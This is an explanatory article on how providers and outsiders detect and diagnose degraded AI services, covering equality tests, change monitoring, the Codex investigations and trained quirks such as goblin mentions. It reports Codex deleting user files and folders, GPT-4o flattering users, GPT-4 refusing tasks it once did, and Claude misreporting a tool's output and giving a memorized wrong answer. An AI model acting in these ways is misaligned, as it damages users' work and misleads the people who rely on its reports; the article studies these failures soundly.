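Customers face the same randomness and can't see the provider's logs or servers. But they can collect many answers and test whether these follow the same probability distribution as answers from a trusted source, such as their own copy of an open model or the same service at an earlier date.

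Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. They compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which the two have the same token or character. They then calculate

distance = (average match within the reference sample) + (average match within the service's sample) − 2 × (average match between the two samples)

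Suppose the reference returns a one-word answer, "mat" 70 percent of the time and "sofa" 30 percent, while the service returns each half the time. Two answers from the reference match with a probability of 0.58, two from the service with 0.50, and one from each with 0.50. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. The distance would be zero if the service had the same probabilities as the reference. Samples from the same model also differ by chance, so the researchers calculate how large a distance chance alone would produce.

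With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, so it typically detected a compressed or watermarked model about three times in four. It was much worse at detecting a model running with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11 of them, and no audit cost more than a dollar.

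This kind of test can find differences that don't show up in an accuracy score. Gao and colleagues compared one company's version of Llama 3.1 8B with a heavily compressed copy of it on programming tasks. Both solved fewer than 10 percent of the tasks, but one wrote incorrect code and the other produced nonsense full of exclamation marks. A service can also differ measurably from the reference without being worse. Across the services, the distance from the reference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

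Passing the test doesn't prove that a service is sound. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, used the test alongside another method and found that what one service sold as GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's own version on mathematics and science questions. But according to the study, a pass covers only the prompts in the sample. For example, a fault that affects long conversations will not show up in short questions.

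### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Because inference bugs can appear at any time, customers would need to repeat such tests constantly. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method that uses token probabilities. These give more information than the sampled token alone because they also show how likely the other tokens were.

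They send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. They repeat this several times to average out the effect of batch size, then compare the averages from two periods. To measure how well this works, they made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, for example by training them a little more or deleting some weights. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

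The new method reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with the new method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

The researchers then monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above a service's usual variation. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details. The method can't distinguish a new kernel from new weights, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the changes were faults. It also requires the provider to reveal token probabilities, which only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway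 to many providers, did.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature of 1, raising one of the tied scores by 0.01 changes that token's probability from 50 percent to 50.25 percent, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises the probability to more than 99.99 percent, so a prompt that used to produce either token at random will almost always produce the same one.

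Exact ties between tokens should almost never occur in theory, but rounding creates many of them, and noise from varying batch sizes makes the engine alternate between the tied tokens. To find prompts that produce these ties, the researchers send thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78 percent of 131 services. In tests on altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 for the same amount.

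Monitoring 53 services for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. According to a public changelog, one occurred because the provider, Together AI, had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method relies on seeing the first token a model writes, so it doesn't work if the provider hides the reasoning that comes before the answer.

Both monitoring methods are much better at finding a permanent change to a whole service than an occasional fault. Each check for tied tokens uses 15 requests. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests at random, 89 percent of checks will miss it (0.992¹⁵). If it affects 16 percent, 7 percent will miss it. Both methods also examine only the first token after a very short prompt, so they could not detect the railway chatbot's faulty kernel, which went wrong after position 4,096.

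### Replaying answers on trusted weights

A tester who has the model's weights can check every token of a real answer. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, relies on how most engines sample. The engine adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. A tester who knows the seed can reproduce them and calculate which token a reference implementation would have picked at each position.

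In a correctly run service, more than 98 percent of the tokens match. Most mismatches are near ties in which rounding changed the result, so the answer's token has almost as high a total as the reference's choice. A faulty service produces more mismatches or larger gaps between the totals. The check takes less computation than generating the answer again, because the reference can process the finished text all at once.

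Token-DiFR detected compression of the weights to four bits with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Compressing the key-value cache to eight bits changes the output less and took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Another test simulated a bug that, for 1 percent of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked at random from the most probable candidates. The method found this bug easily on Llama 3.1 8B. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap could not separate the mildest version of the bug, which chose between the top two tokens, from harmless differences between chips. Counting only the rare large gaps detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens.

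A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations and can detect four-bit weights from only two tokens. But the provider has to record and send these copies, and the variant does not check sampling, so it would miss a bug in choosing tokens.

Token-DiFR requires the provider's sampling code and seed as well as the weights. At temperature zero the seed is unnecessary, so anyone can audit a service that offers an open model, although the audit doesn't test sampling at other temperatures. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's matched the eight-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The harness at Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format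 and system prompt, which probably explains much of why their answers differed, and those answers were not necessarily worse.

Only the provider can use the method on a closed model such as Claude, but it could greatly reduce the amount of testing. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, a random sample of 375 real answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected answer. If the fault changes the choice of tokens as much as four-bit compression does, a few hundred tokens should be enough to flag that answer, along with a few false alarms that engineers would have to check. Comparing success rates instead would take 125,000 graded runs on each side. But replaying answers can't reveal a harness fault like the one that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, because the reference receives the same damaged prompt and picks the same tokens.

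## The 2025 Codex investigation that found no single cause

Both of Anthropic's investigations ended with a short list of faults and dates, but OpenAI found no single cause when it investigated complaints about its coding assistant Codex in October 2025. The complaints had increased around September 15, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex. The *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes this model as a version of GPT-5 trained on real programming tasks, which responds quickly to small requests and works longer on complex ones.

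The forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* shows some of what users complained about. The user who started it had written more than 300,000 lines of code with Codex in August, but reported that about two thirds of tasks now hung or ended with "I could not do this task", and that Codex ignored the designs it received. Most of the user's allowance went on fixing Codex's mistakes, just as OpenAI had introduced new usage limits. The user also thought GPT-5 worked better in other companies' harnesses, which would point to Codex's own software or to the new model.

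OpenAI's usage figures and its employees' experience showed no decline, but the company announced an investigation on October 24. A week later, Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, who leads Codex, reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that the team had found no "conclusive large issue" behind a consistent decline. The team blamed a combination of smaller problems and gradual changes in behavior.

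### Following a complaint to its server

The engineers began by simplifying the system. They removed more than 60 feature flags and started removing 80 more. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off, often for only some users, without a new release. Sixty flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two customers with the same version of Codex could be running quite different software. But if one of the flags had caused the trouble, removing them during the investigation would have stopped the complaints without anyone learning which flag was responsible.

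OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, and improved the /feedback command in Codex's command-line program. Engineers could now follow a reported conversation through every system it passed through, down to the hardware that computed the answer. With the new tools, OpenAI's team went through more than 100 reports a day. A separate squad spent Monday to Friday thinking of possible causes and testing each one until it could rule out that cause or fix the problem.

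### What the team found

| Finding | Kind | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse results on older hardware | Probably an inference bug | Removed the hardware |
| Answers that switch language halfway | Inference bug | Prepared a fix |
| Repeated summaries of long conversations | Harness fault | Changed the summaries and added a warning |
| Deleting and re-creating files | Trained behavior | Planned better training and limits on risky edits |
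| Retrying commands with ever longer time limits | Trained behavior | Planned better training |
| More external tools connected to Codex | Change in use | Advised simpler setups |

The team found the hardware problem by running evaluations on each type of hardware and by training statistical models that used the hardware, software version, time of day and other variables to predict whether users would keep using Codex. Retention is a convenient measure because nobody has to grade the answers. The evaluations are better evidence, though, because people also leave when a service is slow, and older chips may well be slower. A reversal supports the diagnosis, but Tibo did not publish the size of the difference or explain its mechanism.

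Summaries became a problem in long sessions. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex asks the model to summarize it, deletes the conversation and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. In a very long session it happens repeatedly, so each new summary is partly a summary of the previous one. If each round kept 90 percent of the important details, 59 percent would remain after five rounds (0.9⁵). OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that results got worse with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users had also adapted to the feature, which let them continue sessions they would otherwise have had to restart.

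The two trained behaviors appeared when something went wrong on the user's computer. Codex edits a file by writing a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. If the patch doesn't fit the file, the harness prompts the model to try again, but in some sessions the model instead deleted the file and wrote a new one. If something interrupts the model between those two steps, the file is lost. Codex has also deleted files for a different reason. In a July 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux wrote that GPT-5.6 had sometimes deleted a user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one, mostly when Codex was running without its usual protections.

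The longer time limits appeared in sessions whose users found Codex slow, although its average speed had improved. If the model retries a command that can never finish, with limits of one, two, four, eight and sixteen minutes, it wastes 31 minutes. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent and had trained it to rerun tests until they passed, so the habit plausibly came from training. But OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed the habit by changing the training.

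### How constrained sampling can change the language

The fault behind the language switching was in constrained sampling, a technique that forces a model's output into a format that other software can read. Before choosing each token, the engine determines which tokens the format permits, sets the probabilities of all the others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. Unlike top-p sampling, which keeps only probable tokens, this method keeps every token the format permits, including those to which the model assigns a very low probability.

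For example, a format may require an answer to begin with a curly bracket. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and the bracket 0.001, the engine excludes "Sure" and raises the bracket's probability to 1. This normally does no harm, because the model was trained on many examples of brackets and can predict what usually follows them.

A constraint does more damage when it produces a sequence of tokens unlike anything in the training text, which engineers call out-of-distribution. Suppose a vocabulary contains "station" as a single token, but also "st" and "ation". Training text nearly always contains the single token, because the program that splits text into tokens normally produces it. If a constraint checks only the letters, the engine could still choose the two pieces. The user sees the same word, but the model's next predictions become less reliable because those two tokens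 hardly ever appeared together in training.

OpenAI called its bug subtle and did not publish the details, so the mechanism may have been different. In Tibo's example, Codex explains in English that only one part of a program uses a certain function, then switches to fluent Korean to tell the programmer what to change after removing the function. Codex had evidently not lost track of the code. Once a few Korean tokens are in the text, more Korean is the most likely continuation. Claude's TPU fault, by contrast, scattered Thai words through English answers.

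Language switching can have other causes, including training, but the team confirmed that this bug could explain the cases users had reported. It estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. At that rate, a programmer with ten sessions a day would have had up to a 39 percent chance of encountering it within 20 working days (1 − 0.9975²⁰⁰). The bug could therefore have led to many complaints, but it could not have caused a steady decline in the quality of Codex's work.

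### Rejected explanations

Requests from Codex reach the inference engine through OpenAI's Responses API, which converts them into tokens and the model's tokens back into text. The team reviewed more than 100 changes to this code again and compared the tokens that different versions had sent to the engine over several months. They found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools.

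The newlines were worth checking because they are tokens, so they slightly alter the probabilities of everything that follows, and a model trained with one layout could do worse with another. An exact comparison was enough to find them, but showing that they were harmless requires statistics. Evaluations can show only that any effect is too small for them to detect. By the rule of thumb for success rates, ruling out a drop of half a percentage point would take about 51,000 runs with the newlines and as many without. Tibo wrote only that "additional analysis" had shown the newlines to be harmless.

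The team also tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onward. Version 0.45 performed as well as earlier ones and used about 10 percent fewer tokens. Further evaluations found no problems with the web search feature or with two months of changes to the prompt. Errors in setting the folder where Codex works had not become more common. A flaw in how the servers stored logins added up to 50 milliseconds to a request, far too little to explain tasks that hang.

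The engineers ran these evaluations on the live service, so the evaluations could have caught a routing fault like Claude's. But an evaluation covers only the tasks and computers that its designers thought to include.

### The fault that the investigation missed

Ten weeks later, John Zachary Fitch, a programmer outside OpenAI, found a fault that had been in Codex throughout the investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he traced it to version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025.

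Codex runs other programs on the user's computer, such as Python or a compiler. A program normally inherits named settings called environment variables from the program that starts it. Two of these, LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on Macs, list folders with shared code libraries. An attacker could use them to make a program load malicious code, so the new version of Codex deleted them when it started. Programs launched by Codex then couldn't find certain libraries for fast arithmetic or for using the GPU, and often switched to much slower methods without giving an error message.

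In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, an 11-fold slowdown. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on GPUs but doesn't give the timings. On January 8, 2026, he posted the cause, a reproducer and the measurements on GitHub as issue 8945. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanked him and acknowledged slowdowns of more than ten times.

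According to the note attached to OpenAI's *fix*, engineers had added the deletion as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem. The note also cites an earlier issue, number 8472, so Fitch may not have been the first to report the symptom. Development builds of Codex skipped the deletion, so engineers using them would never have seen the fault. Even in the customers' version, it affected only computers whose libraries were in unusual places. In December, an engineer had repaired a different bug in the same code, a crash that also occurred only in release builds (OpenAI, 2025), but left the deletion in place.

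This was a harness fault, and its cause was well explained. Fitch identified the change responsible, described the mechanism and had a way to reproduce the fault, and reversing the change fixed it. The fault also exposed a gap in OpenAI's evaluations, which covered version 0.43.0 but found nothing wrong, presumably because none of the tasks needed the missing libraries.

The fault may also have contributed to growing time limits, one of the trained behaviors on OpenAI's list. Fitch lists timeouts among the fault's effects, and giving a command more time is a reasonable response when it suddenly takes ten times as long. OpenAI could check whether the sessions with growing time limits came from affected computers.

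Fitch overstates his case in places. He writes that OpenAI's specialists investigated "for weeks", but OpenAI's report describes about one week. The bug he describes also can't have started the wave of complaints, because they began two weeks before the first affected release.

### How much the result rules out

OpenAI's evaluations make it unlikely that one fault was badly damaging most users' results in late October. But that was more than five weeks after complaints increased, and the evaluations provide little evidence about a fault that had ended by then. They also could not detect a fault on computers unlike those tested, as Fitch demonstrated.

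The new model also remains an obvious possible cause. Complaints increased when the weights changed, but OpenAI's report does not compare GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5. The model was one of the variables in the retention analysis, for which Tibo gives no result. Someone whose work suited the older model better would have experienced a real decline that a search for bugs could not explain.

OpenAI's explanation that several small causes combined is plausible, because such combinations occur. In June 2026, Codex began using up customers' allowances far too quickly. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that OpenAI found several overlapping problems, including too many automatic code reviews, tasks split into unnecessary subtasks, and errors in the usage count. For 2025, OpenAI published the size of only one cause, the language bug, so nobody outside the company can calculate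 their combined effect. It also did not report whether complaints fell after the fixes. Users in the forum thread were still unhappy with later models, though those models may have had separate problems.

Some of the complaints probably had no common cause. Codex was gaining users, and if one in a thousand users complains each week, growth from 500,000 to a million users doubles the complaints even if quality stays the same. People were also connecting more tools to Codex, which makes the model's tasks harder. One participant in the thread, for whom Codex worked extremely well, asked the others which version they used, how large their projects were, and whether Codex hung, refused or wrote bad code. Those are the right questions, because looking for one cause makes sense only if the complaints describe the same failure.

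The evidence best supports several causes, at least one of which OpenAI missed, but it does not show that these causes account for most of what users noticed.

### Reasoning that stops at 516 tokens

A later complaint about Codex was much more specific. Codex records how many tokens a model uses for reasoning before it responds. In late June 2026, vguptaa45 reported in GitHub issue 30364, *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering*, that with GPT-5.5 this count was exactly 516 suspiciously often, with smaller peaks around 1,034 and 1,552.

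*GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) reports that 3,363 of 390,195 responses, drawn from 865 sessions, stopped at exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The article gives the rate as 44 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1.3 percent for other models. These can't be shares of all responses, since even 1.3 percent of 390,195 is 5,073, more than the 3,363 reported. They may count only responses with at least 516 reasoning tokens. The article also describes a rise from 4 percent in April to 53 percent in May as a worsening trend, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, so the user may have changed models.

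The pattern itself is harder to dismiss, because the three peaks are exactly 518 tokens apart. That is 512 plus six, and programmers often divide data into blocks of 512. Reasoning that ended naturally would not stop at such regular intervals. Some users suspected that OpenAI's software limits reasoning according to how hard a task looks. One of them ran the same hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were all correct. If length had nothing to do with correctness, the chance that the four wrong answers would be the four short ones is 1 in 210.

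Adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt reportedly restored longer reasoning, but the phrase could have affected either a program that assigns limits or when the model stops on its own. The model could have learned to stop at block boundaries if its training had also divided reasoning into blocks. OpenAI could tell which explanation is right by checking whether the peak at 516 remains when the same weights run on a reference implementation without any limit.

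OpenAI had not published a conclusion by July 9. According to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Sottiaux announced fixes in May for two issues that "could explain" a 48-hour decline in GPT-5.5, but did not name the issues. The fixes did not remove the clustering, which was still at 36 percent in June. vguptaa45 did not claim to have proved a hidden limit, and the data came from a single user.

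## How a trained behavior is traced to its cause

OpenAI blamed training for two unwanted behaviors in Codex, deleting files and extending time limits, but did not show which part of the training had produced them. In 2026 it went further and investigated why its models had started to write about goblins.

Companies shape a chatbot's behavior mainly through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from reward signals, such as whether a program passes its tests or how friendly another model rates an answer. The cause of a trained behavior is therefore usually a set of examples, a reward signal, or both.

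### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time, and it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

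The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and it varied with the ChatGPT personality users had chosen, which is a set of style instructions that the harness adds to the prompt. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions of goblins rose by 3,881 percent with the Nerdy personality, 737 percent with Quirky, 265 percent with Friendly and 64 percent with the default, and fell with Efficient and Professional. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without it.

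OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. The concentration in the Nerdy personality could still have causes other than training. Its instructions asked for "playful use of language", which OpenAI says partly explains the habit, and people who choose that personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. The comparison over time is more informative, because if the instructions were the same for both models, they can't explain why mentions became 40 times as common.

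OpenAI's researchers then used Codex to search the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that fits this percentage is 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. If either kind of answer were equally likely to score higher in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, creature answers would score higher in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3 percent of the time.

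Comparing answers to the same task removes differences in subject matter, but it still shows only a correlation. Answers that mention goblins may also be funnier, and the humor may have raised their scores. The researchers could have tested this by changing "goblin" to "problem" in a finished answer and scoring it again. Whether the word or the humor raised the score hardly affects what the model learns, because reinforcement learning makes all the words of a high-scoring answer more probable. It does affect the fix, since a reward that is no longer higher for the word could still be higher for the kind of joke that contains it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward was higher for answers that mentioned creatures.

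OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also began mentioning goblins more often without them. OpenAI measured both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, which it took as evidence that the habit had transferred between the two settings. A common cause, such as another reward that favored creatures in both settings, would produce the same pattern. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and measure how often it mentions goblins.

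OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes mentions of goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model that imitates them mentions goblins even more. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These findings show that the habit could have spread this way, but not how much of the increase came from it.

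*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the kind of experiment the goblin account lacks. A judge model with a hidden preference scored another model's answers, and the second model picked up the preference through the scores. The researchers then removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges, which made up a few percent of the variation in the scores. Without it, the model still learned the required format but no longer acquired the preference.

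### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI made four changes in response to the goblins.

| Change | What it altered | Effect that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | ChatGPT's instructions | Fewer creatures from GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removed the reward that favored creatures | Training of later models | No figures |
| Filtered creature words out of training data | Training of later models | No figures |
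| Told GPT-5.5 not to mention creatures | Codex's instructions | No figures |

Retiring the personality comes closest to an experiment, because GPT-5.4 mentioned fewer creatures once the personality's instructions were removed. This confirms that the instructions triggered the habit, but it doesn't explain how GPT-5.4 acquired it. Changing the reward and the training data could help explain that, but OpenAI changed both, so even if a model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

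GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, but by then the rewards and examples that caused it had already shaped the model's weights. Removing those rewards and examples from training could help only later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions.

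OpenAI added a line to Codex's prompt instead of retraining the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless clearly relevant. Users found the line after the model's release in April, and the attention apparently led OpenAI to publish its explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

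The line suppresses the behavior in Codex but doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line, so users could compare answers from the same weights with and without it.

### The flattery of GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had to withdraw an entire update because of a trained behavior. It released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the system prompt, which reduced the problem. On Monday, it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

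OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but was delighted with the next one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), which he compared to a good postmortem of an outage. OpenAI wrote in the second account that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

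Changes that are harmless separately can together train a model to flatter users. As a simplified example, suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on users' approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change makes approval 30 percent of the total, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.85 to 0.69. If a second change of the same size raises that share to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70. An engineer who tested either change alone would find that training still favored honesty.

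OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward also used. A model that had learned to earn those ratings was likely to do well in the test whether or not its answers were good for people.

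Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measurements were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavior problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. OpenAI has since developed Deployment Simulation, which uses real ChatGPT conversations to look for misbehavior, including kinds nobody defined in advance.

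The rollback showed that the flattery came with the update, but not which part of the update caused it, because the new reward, the changes to memory and the fresher data were all removed at once. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI had evidence that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but not that memory increased it in general.

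Testing every combination of three changes would require training eight versions of a large model, which would be expensive. A cheaper test might have been possible, because OpenAI normally tries each training adjustment separately before combining them. If it had kept those trial versions, it could have run its new flattery tests on them without training anything. Neither account reports such results.

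### The laziness of GPT-4

OpenAI gave little explanation when users complained in late 2023 that GPT-4 had become lazy. Developers said it wrote incomplete code, and others said it refused tasks it used to do. OpenAI said it had not updated the model since November 11. It added, in a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, that differences in behavior can be subtle and that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded". People may therefore take weeks to notice a problem that was there from the start.

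The reply rules out fewer causes than it seems to. GPT-4 Turbo was new that November, so the complaints could have been about a trained behavior it had from release. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* mentions tests in which GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer programming problems than its predecessor, and a theory that OpenAI had shrunk the model to save money. The system prompt or the inference software could also have changed while the weights stayed the same.

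Another theory was that GPT-4 imitated people who slow down before the holidays. Willison (2023) quotes results from Rob Lynch, a developer who gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a date in May or in December. The December answers were 5 percent shorter on average (4,086 against 4,298, with 477 answers for each month). According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo objected that Lynch's statistical test assumes a normal distribution, which the lengths did not follow, and he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. That assumption matters little with samples this large, so the objection alone is not decisive, but the conflicting results leave the effect unproven. A 5 percent difference in length would also not explain refusals.

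OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), published on January 25, announced the release of a version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* noted that OpenAI did not explain in detail what it had fixed. Ten days after the release, Altman said that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy too (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause since.

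### Reading a model's internal computations

In 2023, engineers trying to explain a model's behavior had little to study besides its answers and its training. Interpretability research adds a third source of evidence, the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and writing a token. Researchers often break these numbers down with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, into features, which are patterns that each tend to occur with one recognizable concept, such as Russia or fraud. Researchers can also add or subtract a feature while the model is writing, which they call steering. If the behavior changes, the feature can influence it.

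A model may have millions of features, too many to steer one by one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, narrowed the search by estimating how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

contribution = −(effect of one more unit of the feature on the loss) × (the feature's strength − its average strength)

The loss is a number that falls as the answer becomes more probable. If each unit of a feature lowers the loss by 0.2 and the feature is 3 units above its average, its contribution is 0.6. If the feature were at its average, the answer would be about 1.8 times less probable (e⁰·⁶). The formula is approximate because the effect of each unit can change as the feature gets stronger.

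The OpenAI researchers applied this method to a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected 148 pairs of answers, each with one appropriate and one inappropriate answer to the same prompt. They then used steering to test the 100 features whose contributions differed most within the pairs, and many changed the behavior. The strongest, which they named "provocative" because it occurs with outrage and extreme language, increased undesirable validation by 40 percent in a separate, well-behaved model.

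The same feature was also the strongest in a different model, which had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, a spread researchers call emergent misalignment. Adding the feature to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53 percent. Two behaviors that look different to users may therefore share a mechanism. But the researchers did not say they had studied the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and finding a feature does not show which part of the training created or strengthened it.

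Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, contains some of the most detailed explanations of trained behavior. During training, the model sometimes worked out the right answer to a mathematics problem and then kept giving a wrong one. In one case, it calculated several times that a triangle had an area of 24, wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", and finally answered 48. The training software had stored 48 as the correct answer and had rewarded the model for giving it. Anthropic's researchers drew an attribution graph, a map of how features influence each other and the output, and traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. They could therefore explain the behavior as a memorized answer caused by the training error. Anthropic did not report retraining the model with the correct solution, which was the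 remaining step needed to prove this explanation.

Internal evidence can also correct an explanation that seems obvious. When a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct result was 491, Claude reported that the tool had said 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested that Claude was lying, but they became active after it had written the number. The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result had outweighed the tool's. Anthropic concluded that Claude had not deliberately deceived the user, but had then recognized its report as misleading.

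Codex switched languages because of a sampling bug, but early versions of Opus 4.6 did so for a different reason. When someone wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian. Features related to Russia had become active early in the message, before the mention of vodka. Anthropic found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. The model had guessed the user's native language long before it began writing in that language. A fault in choosing tokens would introduce the new language only at the end of the calculation.

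### Tracing a behavior to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior. Distinctive behaviors are the easiest to trace. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a company that exists only in a research scenario about AI deception. Anthropic believes the model learned this from transcripts published with the research. Flattery has no distinctive name to search for, so researchers have to look for its source statistically, then check the result by removing the suspected examples and training again.

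The best demonstration so far is Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which studied OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. The model refused harmful requests until its developers trained it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Afterward, it often complied if the request also specified a format, such as a limit of 50 words. Goodfire's researchers measured how the model's internal numbers differed between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference. In the pairs that matched best, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

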